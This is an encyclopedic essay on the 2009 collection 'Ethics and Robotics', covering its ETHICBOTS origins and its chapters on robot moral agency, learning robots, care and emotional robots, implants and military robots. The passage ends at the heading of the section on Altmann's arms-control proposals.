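# Ethics and Robotics (2009), edited by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg

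## Where the book came from and what its authors meant by robot ethics

*Ethics and Robotics* (2009) is a collection of nine essays on the moral questions people face in designing, using and living with robots. Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg edited it, and AKA Verlag in Heidelberg published it with IOS Press. It has a short introduction and 123 pages of essays, on subjects from nursing robots to armed robots.

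The field was young when the book came out. The engineer Gianmarco Veruggio had coined the word "roboethics" a few years before, and Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, used it to mean the ethics of designing, developing and using intelligent machines. Robot ethics in this sense is for the people who build robots and live with them. Machine ethics, a neighbouring field, is the attempt to build machines that follow moral rules or make moral decisions themselves. The editors, and Peter Asaro in the opening chapter, each had to decide how the two fields relate.

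Capurro came to robots from information science. He told Weng (2017), in *Quest for Roboethics*, that he took his first philosophy degree in Argentina, a doctorate at Düsseldorf in 1978 and a post-doctoral degree in ethics at Stuttgart in 1989. He was professor of information management and information ethics at Stuttgart Media University from 1986 until he retired in 2009. In 1999 he founded the International Center for Information Ethics, a network of some 300 scholars, and became editor-in-chief of its journal, the *International Review of Information Ethics*. Nagenborg was at the University of Karlsruhe while the book was in preparation, and was lead author on a survey of European rules that might apply to robots.

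### ETHICBOTS and the 2006 journal issue

The two editors worked together on ETHICBOTS, an EU-funded project on the ethics of joining humans with robots, implants and software agents. CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, lists the funding call as FP6-2004-SCIENCE-AND-SOCIETY-9 and the coordinator's location as Naples, where the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini worked. *Guest editorial* (Gill and Tamburrini, 2008) describes ETHICBOTS as a two-year "coordination action" under the EU's Sixth Framework Programme. The money paid for workshops, training and publicity. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) dates the project to 2005–2008.

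Its members studied three kinds of integration between people and machines:

- with softbots, software agents that act with some independence but have no body of their own;
- with robots that move about in places where people live, without entering the body;
- with bionic implants, which do enter it.

According to CORDIS, they set out to examine human identity and integrity, the use of precautionary principles, economic and social discrimination, the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, responsibility for warfare applications (including unintended ones), and the bonds of thought and feeling that people form with machines. Tamburrini (2005), in *ETHICBOTS*, planned for them to survey the technology, then choose and analyse case studies. Their stated aim was to shift attention from limiting research to encouraging responsible work.

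The project also produced policy advice, *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (2008). Its ten signatories included Capurro, Nagenborg, Tamburrini, Edoardo Datteri and Jutta Weber. Between them, these five edited the book and wrote four of its nine chapters.

Two more chapters came from Capurro's journal, the International Review of Information Ethics. Jutta Weber, Daniela Cerqui and Karsten Weber had guest-edited its special issue on robots, *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), which appeared late. In their editorial, *On IRIE Vol. 6*, Capurro, Hausmanninger and colleagues (2006) wrote that the journal's spam filter had blocked some submissions as sexually discriminating, without alerting anyone. They asked who would have been responsible if the authors had missed the issue as a result, and whether the filter counted as a moral agent.

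The same editorial called for reflection at several levels. Writers could ask how people live among robots as users, how engineers model the relation between person and machine (for instance, as master and slave or as owner and pet), or why people want robots at all and what values they build into them.

### The nine chapters

Besides Asaro's and Barbara Becker's articles from the 2006 issue, two other chapters can be traced to earlier work. Capurro notes in the closing essay, *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), which shares the book's title, that he gave it as a talk at a workshop in Pisa in May 2007 and that an Italian version came out that July. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney had treated the subject of *Robots in War* (2009) at much greater length in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008). Their own institute, the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group (2009), said in a press release that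 the US Navy's Office of Naval Research paid for that report. The order below follows Capurro's contents list for *Ethics and Robotics* (2009).

| Chapter | Author | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| What Should We Want from a Robot Ethic? | Peter M. Asaro | International Review of Information Ethics, 2006 |
| Robot Ethics: A View from the Philosophy of Science | Guglielmo Tamburrini | None known |
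| Social Robots – Emotional Agents | Barbara Becker | International Review of Information Ethics, 2006 |
| Ethical Reflections on Health Care Robotics | Edoardo Datteri, Guglielmo Tamburrini | None known |
| Robots in War: Issues of Risk and Ethics | Patrick Lin, George Bekey, Keith Abney | Report for the US Navy, 2008 |
| Preventive Arms Control for Uninhabited Military Vehicles | Jürgen Altmann | None known |
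| Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines | Jutta Weber | None known |
| Towards Robots with Good Will | Toyoaki Nishida | None known |
| Ethics and Robotics | Rafael Capurro | Pisa workshop, 2007 |

A later text of Asaro's (2006) *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* is very probably the version in the 2009 book. The copy in circulation does not name the book, but its layout matches that of the chapter by Lin and colleagues, and it cites papers of his from 2007 and 2008. Most of the changes are small, but one is important. In 2006 Asaro imagined someone leaving a grave decision to dice or to a robot, and held that the issue was the moral weight of the choice, not the morality of whoever made it. In the revision he comes close to saying the opposite. He argues that nobody calls a hurricane immoral for killing people, so morality must lie with the decision-maker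 and with how the decision came about. Robots, unlike hurricanes, are artificial, so their designers and users carry responsibilities of their own. He also added to the abstract a warning, already in the body of the 2006 article, against treating robots as moral agents too early. He dropped people's feelings from his list of things that robots should not harm, which is odd because the book has a chapter on emotional robots.

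Becker kept her title. Whether she changed anything beneath it is unclear.

The book covers the ETHICBOTS project's topics unevenly. Two of the project's three strands were softbots (software agents) and implants, but the book has no chapter devoted to software agents or to human enhancement (the use of technology to extend a healthy person's abilities). Capurro discusses both briefly in his closing essay. Three chapters are about warfare, which was one item on the project's list of issues.

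### Thinking about robots and making robots think

The editors' position appears in a few sentences of the publisher's description, which the blog Moral Machines reprinted in *Ethics and Robotics* (2009). They hold that, for the foreseeable future, robots will depend on human ethical scrutiny and on the moral and legal responsibility of humans. They consider the questions that human-robot interaction raises now "theoretically less ambitious, but practically more important" than whether anyone can create moral machines that are more than machines with an ethical code. The book therefore takes the perspective of the human who deals with a robot.

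Capurro and Nagenborg set aside the idea of a machine that does more than run a code of conduct, though they do not deny that an engineer can put such a code into a machine.

Capurro explains the difference through two readings of the phrase "ethics of robots". Robots can be the object, so that people think ethically about them, or the subject, so that robots do the ethical thinking. He writes that the debate sometimes blurs the two, as in talk of "moral machines". Speaking to Weng in 2017, he went further and called machine ethics, understood as critical reflection by machines, an oxymoron. For him, ethics is members of a society reflecting on their customs. He distinguishes this from moral rules, which people can give to a machine while remaining responsible for writing, fixing and interpreting them. Nobody can foresee every situation, so any fixed set of rules covers only some of them.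 When a robot meets a case the rules don't cover, the dilemma belongs to the people who fixed the rules.

Part of this depends on what "machine ethics" means. An engineer who uses the term to mean only that a robot should respect certain rules can accept everything Capurro says and keep working. Capurro's point about fixed rules also needs some revision for robots that learn, where people choose the learning method and the data.

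The vocabulary was far from settled, too. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher James Moor recommends that the main target of "robot ethics" be explicit ethical agents, his term for robots able to make ethical judgements themselves. That is nearly the meaning the editors wanted to keep separate from the term.

In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe* (2008), Nagenborg, Capurro, Jutta Weber and Christoph Pingel had already worked out what a human-centred approach means in law. They assume that robots are not persons and bear no rights, now or in the near future, but leave open whether artificial persons are possible in principle. They start from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which puts human dignity first, and infer that Europeans will not accept robots as "artificial humans" without considerable resistance. This forecast about law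 and politics does not show that a robot could never deserve rights.

Nagenborg and colleagues are unenthusiastic about the favourite puzzle of machine ethics, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one. They think regulators should demand every possible step to prevent such a situation, and they doubt that any law could settle it. In February 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down an aircraft used as a weapon, ruling that this would treat innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others. Nagenborg and colleagues conclude that no law can establish in principle that a few may die to save many, so a programmer could not appeal to such a law. But they want robots to control their own behaviour where this makes people safer. They cite US court decisions of 1975 and 1981 under which a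 pilot who fails to switch on the autopilot in a crisis may count as negligent.

### Asaro's robot ethic

Asaro opens with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people. Should it obey its owner, the more powerful of the two, the one it likes better, or the one with the more ethical request? A human would choose a way of deciding, but a designer has to provide the robot's. If the robot learns, the designer of the learning method is still responsible for how well it works.

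Asaro says "ethics in robotics" can mean at least three things: the ethics of people who act through or with robots, the ethical systems that designers build into robots, and the ethics of how people and robots should treat each other. The second includes the question whether a robot could ever truly be an ethical agent, and the third includes whether it is right to create robot soldiers, police officers or nurses. Asaro wants one framework for all three because he takes each to be an aspect of a single problem, how to distribute responsibility among the people and machines involved. The framework's primary purpose is to prevent robots from doing harm, and its secondary purpose is to clarify their moral status.

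This is why he treats robots as socio-technical systems, meaning the machine together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work. His plainest example is a self-driving car, which he calls "morally simplistic" however advanced its sensors. If it is well designed and follows the traffic laws, nobody should get hurt, and the responsibility that a driver used to carry passes to the designers. If the car carries a fugitive across a state line, or contains a part that infringes a patent, nobody would blame the car, and one has to look to its makers and users to find who is responsible.

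A robot that dispenses medicines in a hospital is a harder example. On a normal day it can serve patients in order of arrival, but if drugs run short in an epidemic, it may have to weigh one patient's need against another's. Whoever programs it to follow the hospital's existing policy also enforces the moral judgements behind that policy. Asaro proposes that people treat the robot as they would an institution's policy. They can challenge it and hold the hospital and the manufacturer to account. He also warns that individuals can use policies to avoid blame by saying they only followed the rules, and that robots may make this easier.

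The chapter's best-known idea is probably the continuum of moral agency. Asaro rejects a simple split between amoral things and moral agents, and points to children, who cannot sign contracts and whom the law does not hold fully responsible. For robots he describes these stages:

- **Amoral:** the robot is an extension of its user, like a gun or a car.
- **Moral significance:** its decisions have moral consequences that it does not recognise, as with aviation systems that override a dangerous command.
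- **Moral intelligence:** designers have built in some ethical reasoning, such as values for outcomes or principles to follow.
- **Dynamic moral intelligence:** the robot learns new ethical lessons or develops its own ethical system.
- **Full moral agency:** this might require consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and reflection on its own ethics. Rights come with it, and so does liability to punishment.

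"Moral significance" is a weak point in the scale. If dice settle who gets the last dose of a medicine, the choice is grave, but the dice are no closer to being agents. On the view that Asaro added in his revision, that morality lies with the decision-maker, a system that doesn't understand the meaning of its choices should still count as amoral. The scale seems to measure both how much is at stake in a robot's work and how capable the robot is. It works better as a description of how robots will enter morally weighty jobs, which is also how he uses it. He argues that robots "will not suddenly become moral agents", and that people will be tempted to call them moral agents prematurely to escape blame.

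Others in the 2006 issue were less cautious. John Sullins argued that a robot can be a real moral agent without being a person if it meets three conditions. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, behave in ways that we can explain only by ascribing to it a disposition to do good or harm, and show an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent. The book does not include his article.

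Asaro is equally wary of attempts to build a general-purpose moral reasoner, which he finds too abstract to give engineers a place to start. He would begin with particular jobs in which dilemmas are routine: medicine, policing and war, where he thinks the need is most urgent.

He turns to law before moral theory to assign responsibility. No moral theory commands general agreement, he argues, whereas courts settle most disputes about responsibility. Legal requirements are also likely to be the first thing that forces engineers to build ethical robots. And the law already covers agents that are not human. A corporation has no conscience, but a court can make it pay damages for a badly designed product without an agreed definition of moral agency.

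He grants that legal and moral responsibility differ and calls the law a starting point, but he relies on it rather trustingly. For example, he writes that commanders are usually held responsible for war crimes while the soldiers who obeyed them are not. But since the Nuremberg trials, obeying an order has not in itself excused a soldier.

### A delivery robot hits a passer-by

In an example that is not from the chapter, a delivery robot turns a corner on a pavement, knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her wrist.

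Asaro's approach can start without an ethical theory. The robot, like the self-driving car, is complicated but morally simple, and blaming it would be pointless. The manufacturer is liable if poor design, bad workmanship or an unforeseen interaction caused the fall. The delivery firm may share the blame if it skipped maintenance, much as an aircraft failure can be due to the part, the design, the maintenance or a mixture of these.

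Unlike Asaro, Nagenborg and colleagues specify who has to prove what. If a robot that can learn causes damage, they want the burden of proof to fall on its keeper, here the delivery firm. If the firm shows that it followed the operating instructions, responsibility moves to the producer. The evidence would come from a "black box" in the robot, which a body set up by the industry could examine. This is part of what they call meta-regulation, a fixed legal frame within which developers and producers regulate themselves. If the robot had only startled a cyclist into falling, they would draw on German law on dogs, which makes keepers responsible for road accidents caused by a badly supervised animal. If a person in another country was steering the robot, two legal systems might apply, which they consider one of the hardest problems with remote control.

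Suppose the robot had to choose between hitting the pedestrian and hitting a child on a scooter. This is a real dilemma in Asaro's sense, and someone at the firm or the manufacturer settled it in advance, knowingly or not, when they set how the robot steers. Asaro would want the public to treat that setting as a policy and challenge it.

The law provides a workable way to decide who pays. It is less useful for judging whether the firm did wrong, since a company can compensate the injured and go on running robots that are too fast for a crowded pavement. The rules that Nagenborg and colleagues collected also have a gap. The EU's 2006 machinery directive requires makers to design out risks to people, but it exempts weapons and machines built for military or police purposes, so the safety law that protects pedestrians is missing in the field where Asaro thinks robot ethics is most urgent.

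Asaro and the editors would treat the case of the injured pedestrian in much the same way, by looking for the responsible humans. But Asaro defines robot ethics more broadly, including the ethical systems inside robots, while the editors set aside the making of moral machines. He also takes seriously the possibility that robots might one day demand rights, perhaps without deserving them under any human theory, and might reject people's reasons for refusing. Capurro told Weng that robots able to reflect critically on who they are belong to science fiction.

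## Positions on care robots, social robots and human enhancement

Five of the nine chapters deal with robots in ordinary life, whether in hospitals, in homes or, as implants, inside the body. Their authors disagree about what should worry people most. Guglielmo Tamburrini is most concerned that nobody can fully predict what a robot will do once it has learned from experience. Barbara Becker is most concerned about machines that act out feelings they don't have, and Rafael Capurro about why people want robots.

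### Predicting a robot that learns

Tamburrini (2009), in *Robot ethics*, treats the subject as a branch of applied ethics with familiar issues such as autonomy, liability, privacy and fair access to technology. He adds the methodological point that who should answer for a robot's actions depends partly on what its makers could have known about its behaviour, which is a question for the philosophy of science.

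Tamburrini had already worked on this question with Dante Marino. Their 2006 paper, *Learning robots and human responsibility*, begins with the user manual. Buyers would like the manual to guarantee how the robot will behave under normal conditions, but the robot's makers may be unable to guarantee this because homes and offices vary so much that it has to learn general rules from examples.

Engineers usually collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as pictures marked "tiger" or "not a tiger". The machine finds a rule that fits them, and the engineers try the rule on a test set kept out of training. If it does about as well there, they take this as evidence that it will do well on new pictures. The inference depends on the examples being typical. If they aren't, the rule may fit both sets and still fail in use, a problem known as overfitting. Marino and Tamburrini cite a study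 of ID3, a method for learning decision trees, in which overfitting cut accuracy by 10–25% on most of the problems tried. They think that justifying the assumption of typical examples is as hard as the philosophical problem of induction, which is how past cases can justify a conclusion about new ones.

A calculation that is not in their paper shows how little a test record without failures can establish. Suppose a robot hands people a glass of water 1,000 times and never drops one. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. At 95% confidence, the engineers can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 0.3%, but not lower ones. At fifty glasses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean a dropped glass about once a week. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 trials without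 a failure. This assumes that real use resembles the trials. If the testers had steady hands and the users have a tremor, the figure applies only to people like the testers.

Learning theory offers something stronger. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a problem counts as learnable if an algorithm can use random examples and a reasonable amount of computing to find, with high probability, a rule that is almost right. Engineers can set both the probability and the accuracy as close to 100% as they like. But some simple-looking problems are not learnable in this sense, such as learning a rule of the form "either all of these conditions hold, or all of those do". The proof requires the learner to state its answer in the same form, and relies on a standard conjecture about computational complexity. The framework also assumes that the machine can express a rule close to the right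 one and, in its basic form, that all the examples are labelled correctly.

Even where the theory applies, it limits how often the robot errs but not how serious the errors are, and a rare mistake may happen at the top of the stairs. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, therefore call for research that would help people anticipate harmful errors and deal with those selectively. For example, overlooking a person in the robot's path is worse than stopping for a shadow, and engineers can often reduce the first kind of error by accepting more of the second. Telling a robot to keep away from people is not enough either, because the methods for doing this become much less reliable as its surroundings get more crowded.

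### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can be responsible for a robot whose behaviour nobody can predict. In his view, people are responsible only for what they control, and the makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict its behaviour well enough to control it. Since nobody else could be responsible, he concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

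Marino and Tamburrini accept the limits on prediction but reject the conclusion drawn from them. Courts have long held people responsible for harm they did not control: parents for their children, owners for their pets, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Under an old legal maxim, *ubi commoda ibi incommoda*, whoever takes the benefits should also bear the burdens. In such cases the main task is to decide what damage a society can tolerate and how to distribute compensation.

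That settles liability, but Matthias was also writing about moral responsibility, and Marino and Tamburrini concede that a lack of control may leave nobody to blame. They may concede too much, because a manufacturer that cannot control a particular accident still controls the decision to sell a robot that nobody has tested in a crowded kitchen. Their own remarks on responsibility for the future suggest a similar view. They want computer scientists and roboticists to assess risks and benefits, improve the learning methods and act as whistle-blowers, and they want a wider public to help decide whom the robots should benefit.

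### Robots in health care

In *Ethical reflections on healthcare robotics*, Datteri and Tamburrini (2009) survey robots for surgery, diagnosis, rehabilitation, prosthetics and the assistance of elderly and disabled people. They identify ethical problems concerning the protection of physical and mental integrity, autonomy, responsibility and fair access to medical resources.

Medicine shows why the choice of trials matters. Engineers might test a walking aid on patients recovering from knee surgery, but at home it may have to support someone with Parkinson's disease, who takes short steps and sometimes freezes. A fall would harm the patient's physical integrity, and whether the maker should have foreseen it depends on how far the trials covered such patients.

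People's responses to a robot also depend on where it is used. In *Ethics of Social Robotics*, a later survey, the roboticist Torras cites research by Mutlu and Forlizzi on robots that took laundry out of patients' rooms. People in a postpartum unit and a cancer unit responded to them in opposite ways, so a trial in one unit would have been a poor guide to the other.

Respect for a patient's autonomy is harder to test for. Torras points out that a robot that can monitor a patient's health and make decisions about it may conflict with the patient's right to refuse treatment. How far carers should follow the patient's wishes may depend on her state of mind, which is difficult to judge and changes over time. Failure rates don't measure this problem, because a robot can work as its designers intended and still override a patient who was entitled to refuse.

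Datteri (2013) later used injuries from operations with the Da Vinci surgical robot to argue, in *Predicting the Long-Term Effects of Human-Robot Interaction*, that existing law and concepts can settle most disputes about responsibility for past harm. He added that many questions about preventing future harm are really familiar engineering problems. This is convincing for an instrument that a surgeon steers, but less so for effects that take years to appear, such as changes in how a prosthesis wearer moves, because a six-month trial cannot reveal the effects of ten years' use.

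### Becker's doubts about emotional machines

Becker's concern would remain even if a robot passed every test. In *Social robots*, the article on which her chapter is based, Becker (2006) examined researchers' attempts to give robots and on-screen characters faces, gestures and moods. The researchers hoped that people would trust such machines and talk to them for longer. The intended uses were teaching software, advice services, toys, therapy for autistic children and "social caretaking" for people who live alone.

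She describes how engineers make a machine look sad. Psychologists draw up a list of basic emotions that are supposed to be the same in every culture. One much-cited list, from 1988, has seven: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, shame, pride and despair. Other researchers match emotions to expressions. Isabella Poggi did this partly from videos of musicians and conductors, and her tables pair fear with an open mouth, tense lips and wide eyes. Programmers then use such tables to build agents like MAX, at the University of Bielefeld, which responds to an insult with words and a sad face.

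Becker distrusts the tables because, she argues, observers tend to see what they want to see, and the same expression can mean different things in different people and situations. Machines built this way reproduce stereotypes of feeling. Her doubt has held up well. Torras warns that a robot that misreads someone's mood might fail to call an emergency service, and that face and expression recognition can have much higher error rates for minorities who are scarce in the training data. She also cites the lie detector, which people widely trusted although it was more likely to stigmatise the innocent than to find the guilty.

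Becker also worries about what users will believe about the machines. Children have always given dolls a personality, usually knowing that they were dolls, and she sees no serious harm in this. The problem becomes acute when therapists or care services use the machines in earnest and people come to regard them as equal partners. Drawing on the philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Zygmunt Bauman, she argues that people accept responsibility for one another by sensing and answering each other's needs, largely through eyes and voice. A machine has no needs, so people don't practice sensing and answering them when they spend time with it.

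Part of that argument has dated. Becker thought that robots' empty eyes and lifeless voices would not evoke a real response, but synthetic voices can now sound lively, and people hold long personal conversations with chatbots that have no eyes. She already had contrary evidence in 2006. In the Aurora project, autistic children imitated very simple robots, followed their "gaze" and seemed less afraid of them than of people, though she doubted that this justified using the robots in therapy. Torras reports that some bonding is inevitable whatever a robot looks like, and that people tend to treat a talking machine as if it had some sort of consciousness, even when they know what it is. If so, Becker underestimated how strongly people respond to robots, and her worry about mistaken beliefs becomes more serious.

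It is less clear whether the bonds do harm. Torras lists some plausible dangers: children who see less of their family and friends may not learn to empathise, and relatives may leave an old person to the robot. But she cites Vallverdú and Casacuberta, who consider empathy the key emotion in health care and want machines to detect and mimic it. Human carers also sometimes feign affection for a patient's good.

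Becker called the social effects speculative and asked for long-term studies. Psychologists have since studied how people and robots interact, and in *Human-robot dynamics*, Boch and Thomas (2025) reviewed the theories and findings to bring them into the ethical debate. They covered, among other things, what leads people to accept social robots. But acceptance is a poor measure of the harm Becker feared, because someone who has come to see a machine as a friend will accept it readily.

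Her own proposal is modest. She would ask what a robot can do among the people around it, rather than how human it can seem, and would limit its powers to those tasks. A robot that reminds someone to take her tablets needs a clear voice, but it doesn't need to look hurt when she refuses. People may want somewhat more than this. In a field study by Dautenhahn and colleagues, which Torras cites, participants gave much higher priority to humanlike communication from a robot assistant than to humanlike behaviour or appearance.

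### Nishida and "good will"

Toyoaki Nishida's title, *Towards Robots with Good Will*, suggests a more hopeful aim, but "good will" can mean two different things. In Kant's ethics, it is the will to do what is right because it is right, and only an agent able to grasp moral reasons can have it. A robot with this kind of good will would be a moral machine in the full sense, an idea the editors set aside.

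In everyday speech, good will is only a friendly readiness to help. An engineer could build a robot that has this by making it work out what people are trying to do and assist them, without making any claim about its inner life. The editors could accept such a robot, and so could Becker, as long as it did not pretend to be fond of anyone. The title alone does not settle which meaning Nishida intends, so it cannot show how far he departs from the editors or Becker.

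### Capurro on desire, data and implants

In the book's closing essay, Capurro asks why people want to live with robots. He grants the simple answer that robots are useful and can take over dangerous work. He then turns to the French thinker René Girard's idea of mimetic desire, which holds that people want things because others want them. Such desire breeds imitation, envy and rivalry.

People may envy a robot for what it is and treat it as a model or a rival. Capurro thinks this feeds the wish for human enhancement, for instance through implants. People may also envy others who own robots, which raises the issue of justice in a future "robot divide".

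Capurro calls robots "masks of human desire" because whatever a robot seems to desire comes from the people who made it, so anyone who imitates a robot is indirectly imitating human wishes. He takes the image from Plato's *Symposium*, in which a satyr's mask hides images of the gods, and from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who read those images as an object of desire that nobody can attain. The danger is that people who see a robot as the fulfilment of this desire may treat everything, including themselves, as a means to it. Capurro sets human dignity as the limit. He also suspects that talk about robots can distract people from violations of real people's rights.

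Girard's theory is more useful for explaining implants than robots. When one person gets an implant, others can easily feel pressure to get one too. But a hospital may buy a dispensing robot simply to reduce errors, and Capurro offers no evidence about why people buy robots.

From the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights he draws three practical questions, citing its articles on dignity, personal integrity, liberty and security, data protection, the elderly and people with disabilities:

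- Who is responsible when a team of humans and robots produces an undesired result?
- How should society regulate AI agents that monitor and process personal data?
- May people use bionic implants to enhance their physical and intellectual abilities, rather than to restore them?

Capurro leaves all three questions open. The question about data also covers softbots (software agents). Capurro notes that they too affect the physical world, which makes it hard to separate them clearly from robots. Marino and Tamburrini had observed that softbots often use the same learning methods as robots, and that an agent may guess what a user wants before she knows it. Someone must also be responsible for the systems that collect the data. Capurro does not consider surveillance purely harmful, because the same infrastructure might also allow new kinds of community.

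The essay's most disturbing case concerns enhancement. Perhaps only an elite will be able to become cyborgs. At worst, Capurro writes, unemployed people might have to take implants to do certain jobs. He does not say who would force them. A state could make benefits conditional on the operation, but Girard's mechanism might be enough without a law. Once many warehouse workers have an implant, employers may expect it, and the rest would have to choose between surgery and unemployment. The Charter requires free and informed consent in medicine, and consent under that pressure is free only in a limited sense. Capurro also asks whether enhanced people would have a special kind of responsibility, and what would follow for those who supply the technology.

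He sees no need to decide now whether robots are persons, and he thinks bioethics should have taught people to avoid abstract arguments about agency.

Capurro also raises an objection to his own theory by asking who the "we" are whose desires robots reflect. Engineers design most robots, in what feminist critics describe as a masculine culture, and other people may not relate to the machines as the engineers do. Culture may matter too. In his later survey of the field, Capurro lists an article in which Naho Kitano connects Japan's favourable attitude to robots with animism and with *rinri*, Japanese ethics. The objection is serious because an old woman whose family installs a care robot may never have wanted it, and the robot then reflects the desires of her family and of the company that sold it.

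### Where the five chapters part

Tamburrini and Datteri see the danger mainly in what robots do, and think better trials and learning methods can reduce it. For Becker, technical progress could make things worse, since a more convincing companion is also more misleading. If Nishida means only helpful robots, he could agree with the engineers without accepting the idea of moral machines, which the editors reject.

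Becker and Capurro both object to loose talk of machines that feel and decide. Becker would leave simulated emotion out of the design, while Capurro first wants to understand why people asked for it, because he thinks people define themselves by comparison with robots much as they do with animals or gods. On that view, they could do so even with a robot that has no face.

The law can also help more in some of these cases than in others. Tamburrini's answer to the responsibility gap works best when someone has a definite injury, such as a broken hip, for which a court can order compensation. It would be much harder to bring a claim on behalf of a child who had learned less about other people's needs, or a worker who agreed to an implant because everyone else at the warehouse already had one.

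## Positions on military robots

In the book's three chapters on war, Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney want armies to develop armed robots carefully, the physicist Jürgen Altmann wants states to limit them by treaty before they spread, and Jutta Weber distrusts the phrase "ethical machines". By 2009 the United States was already using armed drones in Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan, but a person decided on each attack by remote control. Much of the argument concerns the next step, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

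### Better than soldiers

Lin and colleagues, like the roboticist Ronald Arkin, want a military robot that breaks the international laws of war and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when force may be used) less often than human soldiers do. They don't require it to always make the right decision. A robot has no comrades to avenge, and it doesn't get tired or frightened. It could also record what the soldiers around it do, which might deter some of them from crimes.

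To show how low a standard human soldiers set, they cite a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines believed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life, and about 10% said they had mistreated an Iraqi non-combatant unnecessarily. Fewer than half would have reported a team member for unethical behaviour.

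These figures are about cruelty and silence, and a machine without anger has an obvious advantage there. We can learn little from them about honest mistakes, such as shooting a farmer because his spade looks like a rifle, and a machine might well make more of those. Lin and colleagues imagine a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. They think the robot would be less likely to shoot her than a soldier full of adrenaline. But the robot's calm helps only if it can tell a running child from an attacker.

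"Robots in War: Issues of Risk and Ethics" acknowledges that military robots have failed. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. The paper also raises the concern that robots are being introduced too quickly, because Congress wanted a third of America's deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

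They sort the problems into six groups:

- legal: who answers for unlawful harm, whether a robot may refuse an order, and whether soldiers can consent to working beside risky machines;
- just war: whether a robot may decide to attack, whether robots make war easier to start, and whether the laws of war are precise enough to program;
- technical: telling fighters from civilians, faults in the first generation of robots, hacking, and officers who override the safeguards;
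- human-robot: trust in a squad when a robot records everything, robots that defend themselves, and relations with local people;
- societal: desperate tactics by weaker enemies, the spread of the technology to other countries, and its later use in civil security;
- other and future: robot rights, the precautionary principle, and militaries that use ethicists as cover.

### A robot refuses an order

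In one case described by Lin and colleagues, a commander orders a robot to attack a house that harbours insurgents. The robot, whose sensors can see through walls, detects many children inside and refuses because it has been instructed to minimise civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the army should defer to the robot, which may have better information, or to the commander, whose order is legitimate as far as she knows. They also leave open who is responsible for what happens next, and whether human soldiers would then gain more room to refuse orders.

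Some of the difficulty disappears if the robot can report what it has detected, because the officer then knows about the children and is responsible in the ordinary way if she repeats the order. But the laws of war forbid an attack that endangers civilians only if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military gain. A robot that refuses whenever it detects a child is therefore stricter than the law, and insurgents who learn this may keep children in the house. A robot that weighs the harm needs numbers, such as how many civilians it may kill in order to kill one high-ranking fighter, and Lin and colleagues point out that nobody has supplied them.

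The robot's sensors may also be wrong, and the house it refuses to attack may hold only armed men, who later kill a patrol. An army could rule that the commander is always responsible, but Lin and colleagues think this may oversimplify matters if inadequate testing let the fault through. An override would let the officer correct the robot, but it would also let a rogue officer make the robot commit a crime. A mistaken refusal can lead to deaths, but it usually leaves time to send someone to look, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken attack. This favours letting the robot refuse and requiring any officer who overrides it to do so on the record.

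### Whether robots make war easier to start

A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may fight more readily. Lin and colleagues reply that this objection, taken to its extreme, would rule out armour and better battlefield medicine, and would favour making war as brutal as possible so that nobody starts one. A country that gave up robots for this reason would also be at a disadvantage, because others probably wouldn't follow.

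The reply works against anyone who thinks that reducing soldiers' risks is always wrong, but not against someone who welcomes armour and counts extra wars as a harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that robots halve the civilian deaths in a typical intervention, from 200 to 100, but a government with no soldiers at risk intervenes three times in a decade instead of once. Civilian deaths over the decade rise from 200 to 300, even though each intervention kills fewer civilians. Armour also differs from robots because it protects soldiers whom a government has already had to send.

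Altmann gives a real example in *Unbemannte bewaffnete Systeme* (2013), a booklet from the German peace research foundation Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung. He finds it hard to imagine Pakistan tolerating crewed American warplanes in its airspace, yet American drones carried out attacks there. This is evidence about how governments behave, which Lin and colleagues don't offer. It doesn't prove that the drones caused the campaign, since the United States might have found another way to attack.

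### Research without a pause

Lin and colleagues reject a moratorium on research, at least for now. They argue that most of the dangers are not imminent enough to justify one, that ethicists can investigate them while engineers keep building, and that a ban by one country would mostly handicap that country. They also want to prevent a public backlash like the one that stalled genetically modified food.

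Investigating in parallel is hard to reconcile with their own view that no test can catch every fault in a program of millions of lines, because armies will learn from casualties about any faults that appear only in use.

The US Navy sponsored this chapter and the longer report behind it. Lin and colleagues discuss the possibility that a military will point to the ethicists working on a problem as a reason to proceed, without any real plan to reduce the risks. They answer that outsiders would easily notice, though perhaps too late, and that one can measure a military's commitment by how much it spends on such research. Their other test, whether defence organisations follow the advice they receive, is better, because a military that only wanted to look responsible would spend money on ethicists too.

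### Altmann's limits in advance

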